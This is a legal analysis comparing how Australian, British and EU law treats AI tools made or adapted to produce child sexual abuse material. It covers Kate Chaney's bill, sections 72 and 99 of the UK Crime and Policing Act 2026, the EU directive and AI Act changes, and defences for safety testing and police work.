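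In *Monis v The Queen* (2013), Australia's High Court split three to three on whether the federal offence of using the post offensively was valid. The defendant was accused of sending offensive letters to the families of dead soldiers. The tie left a lower court's ruling in place, so the prosecution could proceed. The letters criticised Australia's part in a war, which gave them political content that a sexual image usually lacks.

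Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have human rights statutes that protect expression more generally. Judges there must interpret local laws in line with those rights where possible, but cannot strike a law down. The statutes do not apply to the federal Criminal Code, so they are of little use to a person charged under federal law.

As a result, the Australian government has never had to prove its reasons in court. When it told Parliament in 2019 that there was a "likelihood" of dolls increasing the risk to children, no judge could require evidence before upholding the ban. The same is true of its older claim that invented images could increase demand for real ones. A Canadian government would have had to show a reasoned risk of harm, and an American one a direct connection with abuse. Lawmakers in either country could copy the wording of Australia's image ban, but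 they would have to supply evidence to support it.

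## Applying the likely-use test to AI tools

The Kentucky Attorney General's argument that a child-like doll is a device might justify a ban on some AI tools, but it cannot justify a ban on images, because a picture has no function apart from what it shows. An image program has a function that does not depend on any one picture, so a court could ask what the program is for, much as it asks what a doll is for. The likely-use test should therefore fit an AI tool better than it fits an image.

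The likely-use test is easier to apply to a tool built only to make child abuse material than to an image model that millions of people use for ordinary pictures and a few misuse. Lawmakers in Australia, Britain and the European Union have each tried to ban the purpose-built tool without banning the general one, but their wording differs.

### The gap in Australian law

The existing definition of child abuse material does not cover an AI tool. Its paragraphs on images and text require a depiction or a description, which does not exist until someone uses the tool to produce it. Its paragraph on dolls requires an object that resembles a child's body. In July 2025, independent MP Kate Chaney said that possessing the images was a crime but "it's not illegal to possess these particular types of AI tools", as Cyber Daily reported. The police officers' union, the Australian Federal Police Association,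 made the same point that September in *AFPA supports bill to criminalise AI child abuse tools* (2025).

Federal law has covered abuse images of invented figures since 2005, so the gap is narrower than Chaney sometimes suggests. Her web page, *Criminal Code Amendment Bill*, claims that synthetic abuse content often evades current laws, which may be true of the tools but not of the images. Anyone who uses a tool to make illegal images can already face a production charge. A supplier can also be guilty of helping a customer under the ordinary rules on complicity, but prosecutors must prove that the customer committed an offence and that the supplier meant to help. A separate tool offence would therefore matter most when police find a tool but no images, or a supplier whose customers they cannot identify.

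### Chaney's two offences

Kate Chaney introduced her bill on 28 July 2025, according to her *Private Member's Bill cracks down on AI tools* (2025). The bill would make it a crime to use a carriage service to download, access or supply a technology whose "sole or dominant purpose" is to create child abuse material. Offering such a technology, or enabling someone else to access it, would also be a crime. The maximum penalty would be 15 years in prison, the same as for possessing a doll.

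The bill text from the Parliament of Australia specifies no mental element for this offence, so the Code's general rules would apply, as they do to dolls. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person meant to download the tool and was at least reckless about its purpose, but not that the person knew a carriage service was involved.

The bill would punish obtaining or accessing a tool over a carriage service, but not possession itself, although the police union described it that way. A person who built a tool offline and kept it would not commit this offence, whereas the doll offence applies whether or not a carriage service was used.

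The other offence would punish anyone who uses a carriage service to collect, scrape or distribute data, intending to train or create a technology of the banned kind. The maximum penalty would again be 15 years. The data need not be illegal in itself, so the offence could cover a person who gathered ordinary school photographs for this purpose. The likely-use test would not work here, because a reasonable person could not tell from the photographs why someone had collected them. The offence therefore has to depend on the collector's intention, whereas a doll owner's intention is irrelevant.

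Parliament of Australia's *Explanatory Memorandum and Statement of Compatibility with Human Rights* (2025), which Chaney circulated with the bill, corrects one weakness in the government's 2019 reasoning, the assumption that the material shows a real child. Chaney wrote that the material may victimise its subject if it depicts an actual child, and that it normalises abuse in any case. Her statement is less convincing about the tools. It defends an offence of generating child abuse material, which the bill does not create, with the usual arguments about images, including the offensiveness test. It does not explain why someone who has a tool but has made nothing deserves up to 15 years in prison.

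One possible answer is that some tools wrong particular children before anyone uses them. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found adapted models featuring the likeness of 128 named victims of sexual abuse. Anyone who obtains such a model can produce new images of a known victim at any time. A tool that makes only invented children and was not trained on abuse images wrongs no particular child in this way, so the case for punishing its owner rests on the images it is likely to produce.

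The bill had not become law nine months later, on 28 April 2026, when the OECD's AI policy navigator, an international register, still listed it as a proposal. Private members' bills seldom pass in Australia without government support.

### Britain's "made or adapted" test

The United Kingdom has gone further with its Crime and Policing Act. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it took effect that June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police by the law firm DWF.

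Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing for producing child sexual abuse images or "facilitating the creation of" them. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence might also cover a collection of training data assembled for the purpose. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a third of what Chaney proposed. A company director who agrees to the offence, or connives at it, is guilty along with the company.

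Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The Scottish offence applies only to tools that make photographs or images that look like photographs, while the other two also cover tools for making drawings and cartoons that English law treats as prohibited images. On 25 August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked all three offences as not in force.

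Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on 29 June, is a closer match for the Australian doll test. It makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a tool for producing fake intimate images of a person, with a maximum sentence of three years. A tool is covered if "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would think it was for that purpose. The section does not protect minors because it uses a definition under which the image must appear to show an adult, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), issued in October, provides guidance for police on the offence.

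In late August, prosecutors in England and Wales could use a new offence against anyone who supplied a tool for making fake intimate images of adults. The corresponding offence for tools that make abuse images of children had not yet come into force, although prosecutors could already charge anyone who made or possessed such images.

### Two European rules

The European Union is pursuing the same aim through criminal law and product regulation. On 22 June 2026, negotiators reached a political agreement on a revised directive on child sexual abuse, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on criminal law rules* (2026). The revised directive would replace the 2011 directive, which lets member states exempt some privately made images.

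The revised EU directive would require member states to criminalise designing, adapting, distributing and supplying AI systems for this purpose, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026). *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político* describes the systems as "specifically designed or adapted" in a summary of the Commission's announcement by a university centre, the Centro de Documentación Europea de Almería. After the agreement, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still had to adopt the text formally, as Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse* noted. Member states would also need national laws to put the directive into effect.

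The other rule is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI products. A provisional deal reached in May 2026 would ban placing an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. According to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban also covers systems placed on the market without reasonable safety measures against such use. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* confirms that this part applies to systems that were not designed to create such material.

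| Rule | Which tools it covers | Main conduct covered | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney's bill, Australia | Sole or dominant purpose is creating child abuse material | Downloading, accessing, supplying; collecting data to train one | Proposed (April 2026) |
| Section 72, England and Wales | Made or adapted for use in creating abuse images | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Passed, not in force (August 2026) |
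| Section 99, England and Wales | Tools for fake intimate images of adults, as a reasonable person would judge | Making, adapting, supplying | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Revised EU directive | Specifically designed or adapted for abuse material | Designing, adapting, distributing, supplying | Political agreement (June 2026) |
| EU AI Act amendment | Made for the purpose, or lacking reasonable safety measures | Placing on the market | Provisional deal (May 2026) |

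### A model that can make almost anything

Suppose a company trains an image model to produce whatever picture a user describes. The company did not build the model to make illegal images, and almost nobody uses it for that, but a determined user can sometimes get one. How the model is classified depends more on the court's interpretation under the doll test than under the other tests.

Under the doll definition, a reasonable person must think the object *likely to be intended* for a sexual use. That is different from thinking that someone will probably misuse it. If an image model has 50 million users and one in 100,000 tries to make illegal images, 500 people are trying, so misuse is practically certain even though very few users attempt it. The difference rarely matters for dolls, because a doll usually has one owner. A law that banned AI tools whenever misuse was likely would ban every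 popular image model.

The 2019 government memorandum makes the likely-use test harder to apply to AI tools, because it describes the test as concerning a doll's "function or capability". A doll made for sex has little other function, so the two words usually lead to the same answer. A general-purpose model has a lawful function but a much wider range of capabilities, including illegal ones. If a court applied the word "capability" to AI tools, the ban would cover general-purpose models as well as purpose-built ones. To avoid this, legislators who copied the test for AI would have to write "intended" into the statute and leave "capability" out of the commentary.

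The doll test depends partly on whether the doll resembles a child. That requirement can't apply to a program, so a test for AI tools would have to rely on purpose alone. The definition of child abuse material can partly replace the resemblance requirement, because jurors would decide whether the tool was for making pictures that meet that definition, including its rule on apparent age.

Evidence about an AI tool would also be less direct than evidence about a doll. A jury can look at a doll, although the jurors in the Canberra import case still could not agree about one. Nobody can tell what a model is for by looking at its file. A court would have to rely on how the supplier described it, what data went into it, what it will not produce and what its users mostly do with it. That is closer to section 99, under which the reasonable person considers all the circumstances, than to a test of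 the object alone.

"Dominant purpose" gives developers of general-purpose models more certainty. Making illegal images is not the main purpose of the company's model, so the offence in Chaney's bill would not apply. Nor would it apply to a customer who downloaded the model only to break the law, assuming a court judged the technology's purpose and not the customer's. The bill mentions only the technology's purpose, but does not specify whether the maker's plans, the supplier's advertising or the tool's actual use determines that purpose.

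A dominant-purpose test is too narrow for a tool with two purposes. Suppose someone builds a program to make sexual images of both adults and minors, and most of its output shows adults. Creating child abuse material is one of the program's purposes but arguably not the dominant one. The doll test does not require a dominant purpose, so it would still ban a doll intended for both display and sex. A tool test with the doll test's wording would likewise cover the two-purpose program.

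The British "made or adapted" test depends on what someone did to the tool and why. The company did not make its model for abuse images, so on the natural reading it commits no offence. If an offender later adapts a copy for that purpose, the offender and anyone who knowingly possesses the adapted copy are guilty, but the original model stays lawful. This test deals with adaptation better than the doll test does, since a doll's function seldom changes after manufacture.

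According to the government's factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models for abuse images. However, the word "optimise" does not appear in the offence, and "facilitating the creation of" could be read broadly. The Act has a defence for people who possessed or supplied a tool without knowing, or having cause to suspect, what it was, but that defence does not cover making one. A developer charged with making such a tool would have to argue that the model was never "for use" in creating such images, and could not rely on the factsheet alone.

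| Tool | Likely to be intended (doll wording) | Sole or dominant purpose | Made or adapted | AI Act amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built only for child abuse material | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| General model that an offender adapted for it | Banned | Banned if this became its main purpose | Banned | Banned if placed on the market |
| Built for lawful and illegal sexual images alike | Banned | Lawful unless the illegal purpose dominates | Banned | Banned |
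| General model with reasonable safeguards | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| General model with no safeguards | Lawful, unless its marketing suggests otherwise | Lawful | Probably lawful | Banned |

The tests produce the same result for the purpose-built tool and for the general model with safeguards. Their results differ for the two-purpose tool, where the "dominant purpose" test gives the weakest protection, and for the careless developer, whom only the AI Act amendment clearly covers.

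The reasoning behind the doll ban does not cover careless developers. Australia does not require the maker of a shop mannequin to prevent customers from using it sexually. There is good reason to ask more of an AI company, because one model without safeguards can produce any number of illegal images for any number of people, as X users showed when they began making sexualised pictures with Grok. But this argument rests on negligence and scale, so it supports a duty on suppliers, like the one in the AI Act, better than a prison sentence for anyone who owns the model.

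Section 99 shows one way to combine the two approaches. The test is whether a reasonable person would conclude that the defendant supplied a tool for the banned use, and a supplier can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent that use. Britain did not include that defence in section 72. A legislature that wanted to apply the likely-use test to tools for abuse images could start from section 99, change the age of the person depicted and drop the references to consent.

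Dolls also differ from AI tools in that the doll itself is objectionable, whereas a tool is objectionable only because of the images it produces. A tool ban is therefore only as strong as the ban on the images. Where a country protects the private possession of some synthetic images, as the *Anderegg* decision does in part of the United States, its courts may ask why a person cannot also own a program that makes them.

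### Safety testing by developers

Developers may have to try generating illegal images to find out whether a model can produce them, and a successful attempt creates an illegal image. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, told the House of Lords opposition that companies were "legally blocked" from such testing or faced serious legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards had failed.

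The British government responded with a power to create a testing defence through regulations. The defence would protect people authorised by a minister, and would cover extreme pornography and fake intimate images as well as child abuse material. Hanson's letter also mentions testing whether a model gives advice on grooming. Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, according to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025).

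Technology firms and child safety charities could be authorised to test models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, although some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records an assurance to the House of Lords that testing would be subject to "rigorous conditions". According to the factsheet, ministers will also be able to let organisations possess purpose-built tools in order to study them.

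Chaney's bill has no comparable defence. It copies the short list of public benefits that protects people who handle dolls, including research that the responsible minister has approved in writing. A scientist studying a purpose-built tool could apply for that approval. The process would be awkward for a company that tests every new version of its model, because written approval suits a single, finite project and Hanson says safety requires continuous testing.

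The bill's defences also apply only to the new tool offences. A developer testing a general-purpose model would not need them, because the model is not a banned tool. The developer would instead risk prosecution under the existing offences of producing and possessing images, which the bill would leave unchanged. A company might argue that its tests help to monitor compliance with the law, which is on the existing list of public benefits, but that argument is untested and the maximum sentence is 15 years. Australia would need a testing defence to its image offences whether or not it banned the tools.

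### Police and undercover operations

Chaney's bill would give police and intelligence officers a defence if they acted reasonably in the course of their duties. They would carry only an evidential burden, as under the doll offence. The British Act requires defendants to prove their defence, but it protects anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Separate defences cover the security services and staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator.

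Police may need to make images as well as examine tools. The recent Australian legislation that Salter discusses lets them make images in approved undercover operations, but this power does not determine which tools they may use. If Chaney's offences became law, an officer who downloaded a purpose-built tool for an approved operation could rely on the defence for police.

The defence does not depend on how the tool was trained, so an officer could lawfully use a model trained on records of real abuse. The survivors in those records would have the same grievance as if an offender had used it. An approval process could prevent this by requiring police to use a model trained without abuse material. That condition would do little to hinder an operation that needed only an image of a fictional child.
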